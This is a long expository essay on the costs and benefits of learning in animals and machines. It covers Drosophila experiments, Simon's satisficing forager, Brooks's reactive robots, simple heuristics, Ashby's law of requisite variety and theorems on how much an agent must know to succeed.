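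Using the ability to learn may have a cost beyond that of having it. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) found that better learners incurred both costs. *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) investigated the cost of using the ability by repeatedly forcing flies to learn. *Transgenerational loss and recovery of early learning ability in foraging predatory mites* (Reichert, Christiansen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the results as showing that better-learning flies laid fewer eggs than poor learners when food was limited, but not when it was abundant.

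The cost c therefore depends on the environment. With the same r and f, learning could be worth its cost where food is plentiful but not where it is scarce. This may also explain why *What are the costs of learning?* found so little cost in parasitic wasps bred for fast learning. The selected wasps lived as long as unselected ones, had similar fat reserves and laid similar numbers of eggs. Their learning ability declined once selection stopped, which suggests a small cost. But the wasps lived in comfortable conditions, and most of the flies' costs had disappeared in such conditions.

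### Why fixed habits have not replaced learning

If learning survives only where r − c exceeds f, some insects with reliable habits should have lost the ability. Hollis and Guillette object that nobody seems to have found such an insect. Cockroaches, silverfish and mantises can all learn to associate a signal with an outcome. So can young antlions, even though they wait for prey to come to them and seem to have little use for learning. Hollis and Guillette say such learning is apparently universal among insects, but their table lists several groups, including mayflies and earwigs, in which nobody had looked for it.

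They suggest that any nervous system can form simple associations, and that models like Dunlap and Stephens's describe when evolution overrides this ability with a fixed response. The costs would then come from more complex skills. Kawecki's flies partly fit this view, since even the unselected ones could learn, though slowly, and the costs came with faster learning and longer memory. For an animal that already has a brain, c may be mostly the cost of learning better rather than of learning at all.

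In *Constitutive and Operational Variation of Learning in Foraging Predatory Mites*, Seiter and Schausberger (2016) found that mites from a commercial breeder learned no less well than mites from a wild population. They had expected a difference because the commercial mites had lived on a constant and abundant supply of one prey. Mites whose ancestors had eaten only pollen for about 50 generations did lose the ability to benefit from early experience with prey, but this was probably due to poor diet rather than the skill evolving away because it was no longer needed. Reichert and colleagues restored the ability in the next generation, too quickly for evolution to explain, by feeding the mothers live prey for three days before they laid eggs.

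Learning can also affect how quickly a fixed habit evolves. In another experiment that Kawecki reviews, the right fruit never changed. Some fly populations could learn which fruit was right by tasting quinine in the other, and some could not. The populations that could learn evolved a weaker inborn preference for the right fruit than the others did when it was orange, but a stronger one when it was pineapple. Kawecki tentatively suggests that this happened because the flies already preferred orange. When orange was right, learning may have helped flies with a weak preference for it to catch up, so a strong inborn preference mattered less. When pineapple was right, flies that strongly disliked it seldom tried it, so learning may have mostly helped those that were already more open to it.

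### Learning outside the laboratory

Animals that can learn something in the laboratory don't always learn it in the wild. In laboratory tests, honeybees remember flowers that they associate with danger, but in the field they apparently fail to learn to avoid flowers with predatory spiders. Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013) cite this example in *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* and ask whether fruit flies use learning in a more natural setting.

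Researchers gave flies apple and orange jellies for 15 hours, with bitter quinine in one of them. They then released the flies in the middle of a large greenhouse full of plants, with eight pairs of apple and orange traps around the edges. Flies that had tasted bitter orange were more likely to end up in the apple traps than flies that had tasted bitter apple. The effect persisted when the researchers waited until the next day to set the traps. It also appeared when the flies first tasted the jellies while flying freely in the greenhouse.

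This is good evidence that flies use learning to find food amid competing sights and smells. But Zrelec and colleagues counted flies in traps, not surviving offspring, so they did not show that the benefit exceeds the cost. Hollis and Guillette describe a grasshopper experiment that comes closer. Both groups of grasshoppers could learn, but the colour, taste and location of nutritious food stayed the same for the first group and varied at random for the second, which left the second with nothing useful to learn. The first group put on 15% more fat and 11% more other body mass, and completed its last stage of growth 7% sooner.

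### From flies to machines

*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities* connects animal learning with artificial learners. It describes how evolution tunes the speed and duration of memory to an animal's surroundings, and lists the choice of learning rates in reinforcement learning models as another example of such tuning. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. A common rule for updating the estimated value Q of an action after a reward R is

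new Q = Q + α(R − Q)

where α is the learning rate. After ten more tries, the old estimate still has a weight of (1 − α)¹⁰ in the new one, which is about 35% if α is 0.1 but only 0.1% if α is 0.5. A low rate averages out luck but responds slowly when the best action changes. A high rate responds quickly but also reacts to luck.

The comparison is weaker for costs. An engineered agent's costs are mostly money, data and delay, and we can't estimate them from experiments on hungry larvae. The condition that nV(r − f) must exceed C still applies. Suppose that a warehouse robot's fixed program picks the right item 95% of the time, that training would raise this to 99%, and that each wrong pick costs a dollar. Training would then save an average of four cents a pick, so recovering $40,000 spent on data and computing would take a million picks. One robot making 1,000 picks a day would need almost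 three years. A hundred robots running copies of the same software would need ten days because they share the training, whereas each of Kawecki's flies had to learn by tasting the quinine itself.

Delay matters most when an agent learns while doing its task. Suppose an agent chooses between two options, and the better one changes from time to time. After each change, the agent guesses for 20 decisions and is then right 95% of the time. If the better option changes every 100 decisions, the agent is right 86% of the time overall. If it changes every 25, the agent is right only 59% of the time, and a fixed rule that is right 70% of the time would do better.

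Developers can also do the learning in advance. A robot that runs on a trained model but does not update it in use is like a fly with an inherited habit. Its f depends on how well its training matches the place where it works. Figure's household robots did far better with training data on human behaviour than without it, which suggests that such preparation can help a lot.

Designers can also change the environment until a fixed habit works. If rearranging a workplace raises f from 0.6 to 0.95, at a cost equivalent to 0.05, the fixed agent scores 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the learner in the earlier example. Vending machines and factories already rely on this, but few people would rebuild their kitchen to suit a robot. Kitchens differ from one home to the next, but the mugs in any one of them tend to stay in the same cupboard for months. A household robot therefore faces roughly the pattern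 of change in which Stephens expected learning to be worthwhile.

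## How much can very simple agents do?

A household robot that remembers where the mugs are doesn't have to search for them, but some agents can get by searching every time. In "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" (1956), Simon asked how simply a creature could make choices and still behave roughly as sensibly as real animals do. He described a creature that neither learns nor plans far ahead, and calculated its chances of survival.

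### A creature that only has to find food

The creature lives in a maze of branching paths, with meals at a few of the branch points. When it sees a meal, it walks straight there. Otherwise, it takes any path and looks again. Its survival depends on four quantities: the fraction p of branch points that hold food, the number d of paths leading on from each point, the number v of moves ahead it can see, and the number H of moves it can make after a meal before it starves.

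Each move brings N = dᵛ new points into view at the edge of its vision. The chance that none of them holds food is (1 − p) to the power N. Since the creature needs v moves to reach a meal that it has just spotted, it must spot one within H − v moves. Its chance of reaching the next meal is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N(H − v))

Suppose three paths lead on from each point and the creature can make 50 moves between meals. The last two columns give its chance of reaching the next meal when food is fairly common and when it is rare.

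| Moves ahead it can see | New points per move | Food at 1 point in 100 | Food at 1 point in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 77.2% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 9 | 98.7% | 35.1% |
| 3 | 27 | over 99.9% | 71.9% |
| 4 | 81 | over 99.9% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 243 | over 99.9% | 99.998% |

The creature sees further in the bottom row than in the top one, but it is no cleverer. Seeing two moves further roughly makes up for food being ten times rarer. The creature needs a very high chance of reaching each meal because it has to eat again and again. When food is rare, it will probably starve within 29 meals if it sees four moves ahead, but it gets through a thousand meals about 98% of the time if it sees five.

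Stored energy helps too. If the creature that sees four moves ahead could go 100 moves without eating instead of 50, its chance of starving before its next meal would fall from 2.4% to about 0.04%. Northern grouse benefit in the same way, because their large bodies let them go longer without food.

Simon later turned the model into a short story, reprinted in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. Hugo lives alone in a castle of windowless rooms. Each room has four or five glass doors, through which he can see five or six rooms ahead. When he is hungry, he usually walks for an hour or two, at ten minutes a room, before he spots a table with food on it. Simon remarks that Hugo could have estimated how rare these tables were if he had known more mathematics. With four doors and a view of five rooms, every move shows him 1,024 new rooms. If he needs about nine moves to spot a table, roughly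 one room in 9,000 has one, yet he spends only three hours a day searching.

At first Hugo eats whatever he finds. Simon called this satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. He thought natural selection worked similarly, since survivors only have to be fitter than the competitors that lose (quoted in Collins, 2012, *Simon's Models of My Life*). Later Hugo passes up rye bread because he prefers French bread, and his searches get longer. A creature that accepts only one meal in ten is in the same position as one whose food is ten times rarer, so higher standards require more capability even when the environment stays the same.

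The maze makes the creature's search easier than it would be on open ground. Its paths keep branching and never rejoin, so each extra step of vision multiplies the number of places the creature can check. On open ground, each step reveals only a strip about twice as wide as the creature's range of vision, so it would have to see about 120 steps ahead, instead of five, to see 243 new places per step. It could also wander back over ground it has already searched. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose simulation of the model on a grid, shows that fairly direct movement matters as well as vision when food is rare.

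Simon's creature also never runs out of places to look. In *The Advantage of Foraging Myopically* (2018), food never grows back, so a wandering forager gradually uses up the food around it and always starves in the end. Sharper senses don't help every simple agent. In this model, a forager that overlooks some of the food it lands on can live longer than one that eats all of it, because it leaves food for later.

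### Robots without a central model

Simon noticed that his creature resembled the robot tortoises that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter had built around 1950. As Miłkowski (2016) explains in *Models of Environment*, the tortoises headed for moderate light, avoided darkness and glare, and changed course when they bumped into something. When their batteries ran low, they returned to their charging base. A simple agent's behaviour can easily make it look cleverer than it is. Walter, for example, credited the tortoises with recognising themselves because they reacted to their own lamps in a mirror. Miłkowski calls this a huge stretch, since they responded to light and could not tell one thing from another.

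Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the approach much further in the 1980s. Most robots of the time used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route through it and then followed the route. Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensing directly to action. The bottom layer might only stop the robot from hitting things. Once it worked reliably, he added another that made the robot wander, and then one that made it head for distant places. A higher layer could override the signals of a lower one, but no layer held a model of the whole room. Brooks (1991) reports in *Intelligence Without Representation* that robots built this way ran unsupervised in ordinary offices.

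A robot called Herbert collected drink cans. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes how its parts cooperated without passing messages to each other. One layer drove the robot until it stood in front of a can. The arm started to reach whenever the wheels stopped turning, without any signal that a can was there. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. A robot that planned its actions might have needed to revise its model of the world first.

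Brooks thought that AI researchers had overlooked such designs partly because the structure of ordinary computers had shaped their ideas of how thinking works, an argument he made in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991). He accepted some kinds of internal model, though critics often said he rejected them all. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes him as allowing "partial models of the world". He objected to a central model and to explicit goals stored inside the machine.

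Robot vacuum cleaners show how well this approach could work and how inefficient it could be. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which launched the Roomba in 2002. Early Roombas had no map. They spiralled, followed walls and changed direction when they bumped into furniture, and they cleaned well enough for millions of people to buy them. But a robot that moves at random cleans some spots repeatedly before it reaches others. If it sweeps a total area k times the size of the floor, it covers about 1 − e⁻ᵏ of the floor, or 63% when k is 1 and 95% when k is 3. A robot with a perfect map could cover everything in one pass. In 2015 iRobot introduced a Roomba that built a map using a camera, which let it clean the same floors faster by moving in rows and resume where it had left off after recharging.

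### Where reacting is not enough

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) discusses Brooks's claim that perhaps 97% of human activity works without concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept means recognising something that different objects or situations share and being able to combine it with other ideas. Someone with the concept "red" understands that both apples and paint can be red.

Kirsh accepts much of Brooks's case. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle never needs to plan ahead, since a piece either fits or it doesn't, and placing it correctly can't spoil a later move. The player also doesn't need to take in the whole shape of each piece, because trying it in the gap shows which corner matters. Similarly, a robot might recognise every door in a building from two opposite corners, as long as it stays upright and nobody installs a different kind of door.

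In such tasks, the agent can perceive everything it needs at the moment it acts, and no reasonable move leads into a trap. Kirsh names five kinds of activity that often lack these two features: dealing with other agents whose behaviour one has to predict, preparing for things one can't yet sense, following advice or a new recipe, solving problems such as how much paper a parcel needs, and creative activities such as much of language. Making tea for guests combines several of these activities. Simple reactions may be enough for pouring and stirring, but the agent also has to count the guests, find enough cups and arrange them on the tray so that they don't fall on the way to the parlour.

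Brooks doubted that an agent acting in real time would have time to consult an organised memory. Kirsh replies that people choose among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds when they speak, so using concepts can't always be slow. This answers the argument from speed well, but it doesn't establish how much of daily life depends on concepts.

His more specific argument is that a robot that only reacts needs extra design work for each new object. If it recognises a drink can by a red streak and a shiny curve, it can't use the same features to pick up a coffee cup. Its designers could add another layer for cups, and then another for flyswatters, but an agent that represents what graspable objects have in common needs much less work. The reactive robot has a similar problem when its usual methods fail, because it has only a short list of things to try. A person repairing a radio can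 reason about what might be causing the fault.

Later robots bear out much of this. For example, InternVLA-A1.5, the household-robot model that coped well with disturbances, almost never discovered what needed doing. But Kirsh may have overestimated what some tasks require. He argued that a creature needs fairly abstract records to retrace its steps by sight, but a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can return to its dock without a concept of a dock. It needs memory, which is much easier to build than a general ability to handle concepts.

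### Controllers with a handful of neurons

Researchers have also tried to find out how small a working controller can be. Magnuson (1997), in *Does Complex Behavior Require Complex Representations?*, complains that models of the mind often include complex representations where a few simple behaviours would explain the same thing. For example, a female cricket walks towards the song of a male of her own species, and biologists had generally supposed that she first recognises the song and then works out where it comes from.

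In the 1990s Barbara Webb built a wheeled robot that used one mechanism to recognise cricket song and find the loudspeaker playing it. A version she published with Tom Scutt in 2000 had only four simulated neurons in its controller, an auditory neuron and a motor neuron on each side. The auditory neuron on the side nearer the sound fired sooner, and the robot turned towards that side. The robot needed no separate step to recognise the song, because the neurons needed the gaps between the song's pulses to recover and it steered badly if the rhythm was wrong.

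Later studies of living crickets supported only half of this design. Berthold Hedwig and James Poulet found in 2004 that crickets do steer by reacting quickly to individual pulses of sound. But in 2015 Stefan Schöneich, Konstantinos Kostarakos and Hedwig described a separate circuit of only five neurons that picks out the right rhythm. So although the robot had shown that one mechanism could be enough, crickets evolved a separate one for recognizing the rhythm.

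Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka showed in 2019 that a simulated network of four neurons can estimate small numbers of items, even though counting seems to call for more intelligence. The network can be this small because a bee flies close to the shapes in a picture and passes them one at a time. It only has to respond to each change in brightness as an item goes by and keep a running total. It doesn't have to analyse the whole scene, which might otherwise require a larger visual system.

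Machine-learning researchers have built similarly small controllers for tasks whose input is camera images or a screen. In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (2019), Giuseppe Cuccu, Julian Togelius and Philippe Cudré-Mauroux trained networks of 6 to 18 neurons to play old video games. On several games, these networks scored comparably to evolved networks about a hundred times as large. But a separate program first compressed each screen into a short code, so the network only had to choose a joystick move from that code. Each network learned only one game.

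These scores are now well out of date. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, a far larger learning system, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set, including some that require long exploration before any reward. The small networks are still useful evidence that choosing a move can be easy once something else has interpreted the screen.

The same division of labour appears in a driving system that Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues published in 2020. An image-processing network reduced the camera picture to 32 features, and a controller with 19 neurons and 253 connections used them to keep a car in its lane. The whole system had about 75,000 adjustable parameters. When the researchers added noise to the images, the small controller crashed less often than larger ones. The system did not choose a route or decide whether to give way at a junction.

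In 2023 Makram Chahine, Hasani and colleagues tested related networks that had learned to fly drones towards a target in a forest. These networks kept finding the target in other seasons and surroundings, where several standard designs often lost it. Their small size explained only part of this, since their neurons were also designed differently.

Large controllers can also fail when conditions change slightly. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues trained a standard deep-learning system to play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down bricks. When they raised the paddle by a few pixels, the system's scores fell sharply. It had learned to play on one particular screen, and its extra neurons did not help it adjust to the change.

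### A simple rule that beats a complicated one

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple agents sometimes do a job better than complicated ones, whereas the simple agents described so far have at best done it well enough. He calls a rule "ecologically rational" if it suits the environment where someone uses it, even when it ignores most of the available information.

His best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger and knows a few facts about each, such as whether it is a capital or has a team in the top football league. They check the most reliable fact first. If it favours one city, they choose that city and stop. Otherwise, they go on to the next fact.

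Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the take-the-best rule in 1999 on 20 sets of data, with topics ranging from house prices to school dropout rates. They compared it with multiple regression, which gives every fact a weight and adds up the results. On the data used to set up both methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. Take-the-best used 2.4 facts on average, compared with 7.7 for regression.

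With some weights, the rule can stop at the first difference and still give the same answer as adding everything up. If the weights of four yes-or-no facts are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 7, so they can never outweigh the first. But if the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 3, the later facts together can outweigh the first, and the rule will make mistakes that a correct sum would avoid.

But this explains only how take-the-best can tie with regression. To see how it can win, it helps to split a method's average squared error into three parts:

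error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method's predictions are off on average, however much data it gets. Variance is how much they would change if it had learned from a different sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody can predict. For a regression that estimates k weights from n examples, the variance is roughly kσ²/n, where σ² is the size of the noise.

Suppose a courier firm wants to predict delivery times, which vary by about 10 minutes for unpredictable reasons, so σ² is 100. A fixed rule based on distance has a squared bias of 20 and no variance. A regression with ten weights has no bias, but with 25 past deliveries its variance is about 40, so the fixed rule predicts better. With 50 deliveries the regression's variance falls to about 20, and the two predict equally well. With 500 it falls to 2, and the regression is clearly more accurate.

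A sophisticated method can need a very long run of data before it beats a simple one. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the rule of dividing money equally among investments with 14 more sophisticated methods. For a portfolio of 25 assets, they estimated that the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the rule. That is 250 years, during which markets would have changed greatly.

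Even with little data, ignoring information may not be the best policy. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that take-the-best behaves like an extreme version of a statistical method that limits how much the data influence its predictions. Less extreme versions, which limited that influence but still used all the facts, usually predicted best. Take-the-best beat ordinary regression partly because ordinary regression fits small samples too closely. The formula kσ²/n also doesn't apply to today's large neural networks, which often predict new cases better as they grow, even when they have far more parameters than examples.

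A simple decision rule may also depend on complex abilities. Someone who guesses that the larger of two cities is the one they have heard of applies a trivial rule, but remembering and recognising thousands of names takes a sophisticated memory. The Atari players and the lane-keeping controller likewise relied on a more complicated program to prepare their input.

People can also keep using a simple rule after it stops being suitable. The economist Massimo Egidi studied a card game in which two players cooperate to move a particular card to a target. Two strategies work, and the deal determines which is faster. Egidi and Alessandro Narduzzo gave one group of pairs practice deals that favoured the first strategy and another group deals that favoured the second. Both groups then played a mixture of both kinds of deal. Many pairs kept favouring the strategy they had practised, and some used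 it for every hand. When Egidi had individuals play both roles, some got stuck in the same way, so poor coordination between partners cannot fully explain this. Each strategy can be stated in a sentence, but only a minority of pairs reliably noticed which one was faster for a given deal.

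## What is the least an agent must know to do a job?

If a simple agent does a job, then what it knows is enough for that job, but an agent that knows less might also succeed. To establish a minimum, someone has to prove that no agent could do the job with less knowledge. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published one of the earliest such proofs in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in animals and machines.

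### How many responses an agent needs

Ashby's law of requisite variety applies to an agent that tries to keep something steady while outside events disturb it. Suppose the wind pushes a ferry a whole number of metres, from 0 to 7, to the right of its berth, with each distance equally likely. The pilot can see the distance but can only do nothing or move the ferry 4 metres to the left. The best policy is to do nothing when the ferry is 0 to 3 metres off and to move it when it is 4 to 7 metres off, which leaves it 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres from the berth.

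A pilot with two responses cannot reduce the eight possibilities to fewer than four, because one of the responses must handle at least four of the disturbances, and the same response to four different disturbances leaves the ferry in four different places. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes.

Ashby also stated the law in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, so eight equally likely disturbances amount to 3 bits and two equally likely responses to 1 bit. If H stands for uncertainty, then

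H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

which leaves the pilot with at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits. With four responses, at least 1 bit would remain. Only a pilot with eight responses could bring the ferry to exactly the same spot every time.

The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. If the berth had sloping sides that guided in any ferry less than 4 metres off, two responses would be enough, because the sides would correct the remaining error. The law also does not account for whether the differences between outcomes matter. If the gangway reaches 3 metres, all four of the pilot's outcomes are acceptable.

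A thermostat can work with only two responses partly because people accept a range of temperatures. It can also select again every few minutes, and ten selections make 1,024 possible sequences.

### What one bit of information can buy

The ferry's pilot could see exactly how far off the ferry was. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much such information can help. They compared an agent that acts without looking with one that measures the system first. If ΔH is the amount by which an agent reduces uncertainty about the system, then

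ΔH(with looking) ≤ ΔH(without looking) + I

where I is the information that the measurement gives about the system's state. Each bit of information therefore removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their simplest example works like a lamp with a button that toggles it between on and off. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, pressing the button without looking leaves those odds unchanged. An agent that looks first gains one bit of information and can make sure the lamp is off. An agent whose sensor is right only 90% of the time gains about 0.53 bits and can get the lamp off 90% of the time, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp's state.

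With a separate "off" button, the agent wouldn't need to look at all. The right mechanism can therefore replace knowledge. In 1988 Michael Erdmann and Matthew Mason explored this idea with a robot that tilts a tray to slide an object into a known position, so it doesn't have to sense where the object started.

The bound also limits what reasoning can do without good sensors. Suppose that small errors in a system's position double every second, whichever action the agent takes. The agent then has to gather at least one bit per second to stop its uncertainty from growing, or three bits per second if the errors grow eightfold each second. If its sensors supply less than that, it can't keep the system under control, however intelligent it is.

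*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer treatment, specifies that the term for acting without looking must be the best result possible across all starting uncertainties. This is because looking changes the agent's uncertainty, and its actions may work better on the uncertainty that remains.

Reducing uncertainty is necessary for control, but it doesn't guarantee success. An agent that always leaves a lamp on removes all uncertainty about whether the lamp will be on, but it fails if the goal is to have the lamp off.

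### The smallest memory that works

Many jobs also require an agent to remember what it has seen and done. In *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022) proposed a way to define the smallest robot "brain" for a task, one that could not do the task if anything were removed. Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) developed the idea further in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*. They take the robot's body, sensors and possible actions as given, and ask how little its software must track.

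A robot with perfect memory would store its whole history of observations and actions, but the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable. Even if each observation has only two possible values, there are over a million after 20 observations. A practical robot has to treat many histories as the same. Its internal state, which is what it remembers about past observations and actions, records only which group its history belongs to.

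Sakcak and colleagues call a grouping of histories sufficient if the robot can always update which group it is in without looking back at the full history. Formally, if two histories are in the same group, and the same action and observation follow both, the two longer histories must also be in the same group. A sufficient grouping is minimal for a task if it separates all the histories that the task requires the robot to tell apart, and merging any of its groups would break either sufficiency or this separation.

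For any set of distinctions that a task requires, there is exactly one minimal grouping of histories, apart from the names of the groups. It puts two histories together whenever no possible continuation would require different answers from them. This grouping is sufficient because adding the same step to both histories can't create a difference that was not already possible. No sufficient grouping can be coarser, because if it merged two histories that some continuation would separate, the robot would later give the same answer where the task requires different ones.

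Sakcak and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a ring-shaped area that gates divide into regions. Every gate is red or green, and each region has one gate of each colour. A robot that keeps going in one direction therefore passes red and green gates alternately. If it turns back through the gate it has just used, it passes the same colour twice in a row.

Suppose that an observer receives only the colours, and has to judge whether the robot has gone round consistently so far. The answer is always yes or no, but two internal states aren't enough. The sequences red-green and red-green-red are both consistent. If the next gate is green, the first robot has turned back and the second has not, so the observer has to remember the last colour. The minimal observer has four internal states:

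| Internal state | If the next gate is red | If the next gate is green |
|---|---|---|
| No gate yet | Consistent, last gate red | Consistent, last gate green |
| Consistent, last gate red | Failed | Consistent, last gate green |
| Consistent, last gate green | Consistent, last gate red | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed |

Now suppose the robot itself has to go round consistently. It can bounce around a region in a way that lets it through only the green gate, or only the red one. Its only rule is to alternate between red and green gates. This takes three internal states: the start, "last gate red" and "last gate green". The robot needs no state for failure, because the rule prevents it from failing.

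A robot can therefore need less information to do a task than an observer needs to tell whether the robot has done it. The observer has to be ready for anything the robot might do, whereas the robot controls which histories occur and never has to work out whether it has succeeded.

The difference is much larger in another of their examples. A robot starts at one end of an L-shaped corridor and can move right or up, one step at a time. It doesn't know how long either arm is, but it can sense when something blocks its way. If it moves right until it is blocked and then up until it is blocked again, it reaches the far end. It only has to remember whether it has met the first wall, which takes two internal states. If each arm can be up to 100 steps long, there are about 10,000 possible corridors. A robot that has to report which one it is in needs at least one internal state for each, even though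 it can make the same movements.

In other tasks, completing the task takes more than recognising that it is complete. A robot in a maze may have a sensor that detects when it has reached the exit, so it can recognise success without any memory, but the sensor doesn't show it which way to turn.

The result for acting robots is also narrower than the one for observers. It gives the least memory a robot needs to carry out one particular policy, but another policy for the same task may need less. The robot's sensors and actions matter as much as its memory. If the robot in the ring could not choose which colour of gate to go through, no amount of memory would let it guarantee success.

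### Does a good controller have to contain a model?

The robot in the corridor does its job without a map. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) appears to rule this out. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, but people dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

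In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator sees the state of a system and chooses a response. The state and the response together determine an outcome, which the regulator should make as predictable as possible. Varying its response to the same state either changes the outcome, which adds avoidable uncertainty, or has no effect on it, which complicates the regulator for no benefit. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because each state of the system corresponds to a response.

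This sense of "model" is very weak, because the response may be the same for every state. By this standard, a paperweight is a model of the wind, because it keeps papers in place whichever way the wind blows. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that with such permissive definitions, the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original theorem covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex. They prove a replacement for any agent that keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently with information from its senses.

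The replacement has a firmer proof but still sets no minimum on what the agent knows. Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs may be trivial and that they depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the agent. A thermostat's belief might only be that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees.

### What an agent with many goals must know

An agent that can pursue many goals has to know more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that are given a goal and choose actions to achieve it. By "world model" they mean an estimate, for every state and action, of how likely each next state is. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", since people also use it for video generators and learned simulators.

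They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability that an action in one state leads to another never changes, and the agent always sees the current state. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

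The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of up to n subgoals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. With δ = 0.1, it has to succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probability p of any transition, with an error of at most

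√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If p is 50% and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 24 percentage points for n = 11, 7.5 points for n = 101 and 2.4 points for n = 1,001. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals of 1,001 subgoals must still have information accurate to about 7 points.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. For example, an agent might have to push a door 100 times when the door sometimes sticks. Its first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. When r is low, a competent agent bets on more than r. As r rises, it eventually switches to the other goal. If it switches at about 70, the door must open about 70% of the time. An agent slightly worse than the best may switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate has some error.

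The agent can do the job without knowing about rare events. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of breaking a machine. With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the agent may act as if the machine never breaks. With n = 1,001, the error is at most about half a percentage point, and the agent must account for the danger.

A short-sighted agent, whose goals all concern only the immediate result of its next action, needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work. For example, it will choose the door that opens more often whether the two doors open 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for all such goals even though no one could work out any useful limits on the probabilities from its choices.

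They also tested whether the method works when an agent doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents on different amounts of experience in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate world model from the agents' choices, and the model's average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

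Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit model of the world. The theorem counts against trying to build very general agents without a world model. But it doesn't apply to Brooks's can-collecting robot, Herbert, which had one fixed job and took no instructions.

The theorem proves only that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain the same information without predicting anything. The goals in the proof are also rather artificial, since choosing between "at most 70 times" and "more than 70 times" is close to answering a question about the probability itself.

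### Randomness, hidden states and gaps in knowledge

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses simpler goals, in which the agent only has to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If it would rather bet on the door opening once than on its sticking three times in a row, then p, the chance that the door opens, must be at least (1 − p)³, so p is at least about 32%. Enough such choices determine p, with an error that shrinks faster than in the original bound as the goals get longer.

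Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5. These agents must still know their environment, though their randomness makes that knowledge harder to extract.

The extension to agents that can't see everything implies, oddly, that even an agent that sees nothing would need to know the environment's probabilities. This is because the goals refer to the true state of the world and have no time limit. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random until it has visited the right place often enough, and may achieve its goal without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that the agent might not need to know the underlying world if the goals concerned only what it can observe. The result might also fail if the agent had limited time.

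Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether one failure rate can describe everything an agent does. They consider agents that see the current state and always respond to it in the same way for a given goal. They proved that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any fraction, however small, some goal is long enough that the agent's success rate falls below that fraction of the best possible rate. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to succeed at a step would be about half as likely to succeed at a goal that repeats the step 69 times. An imperfect agent therefore can't realistically be described as competent at every goal, however long. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues, who assume competence only up to a given number of subgoals.

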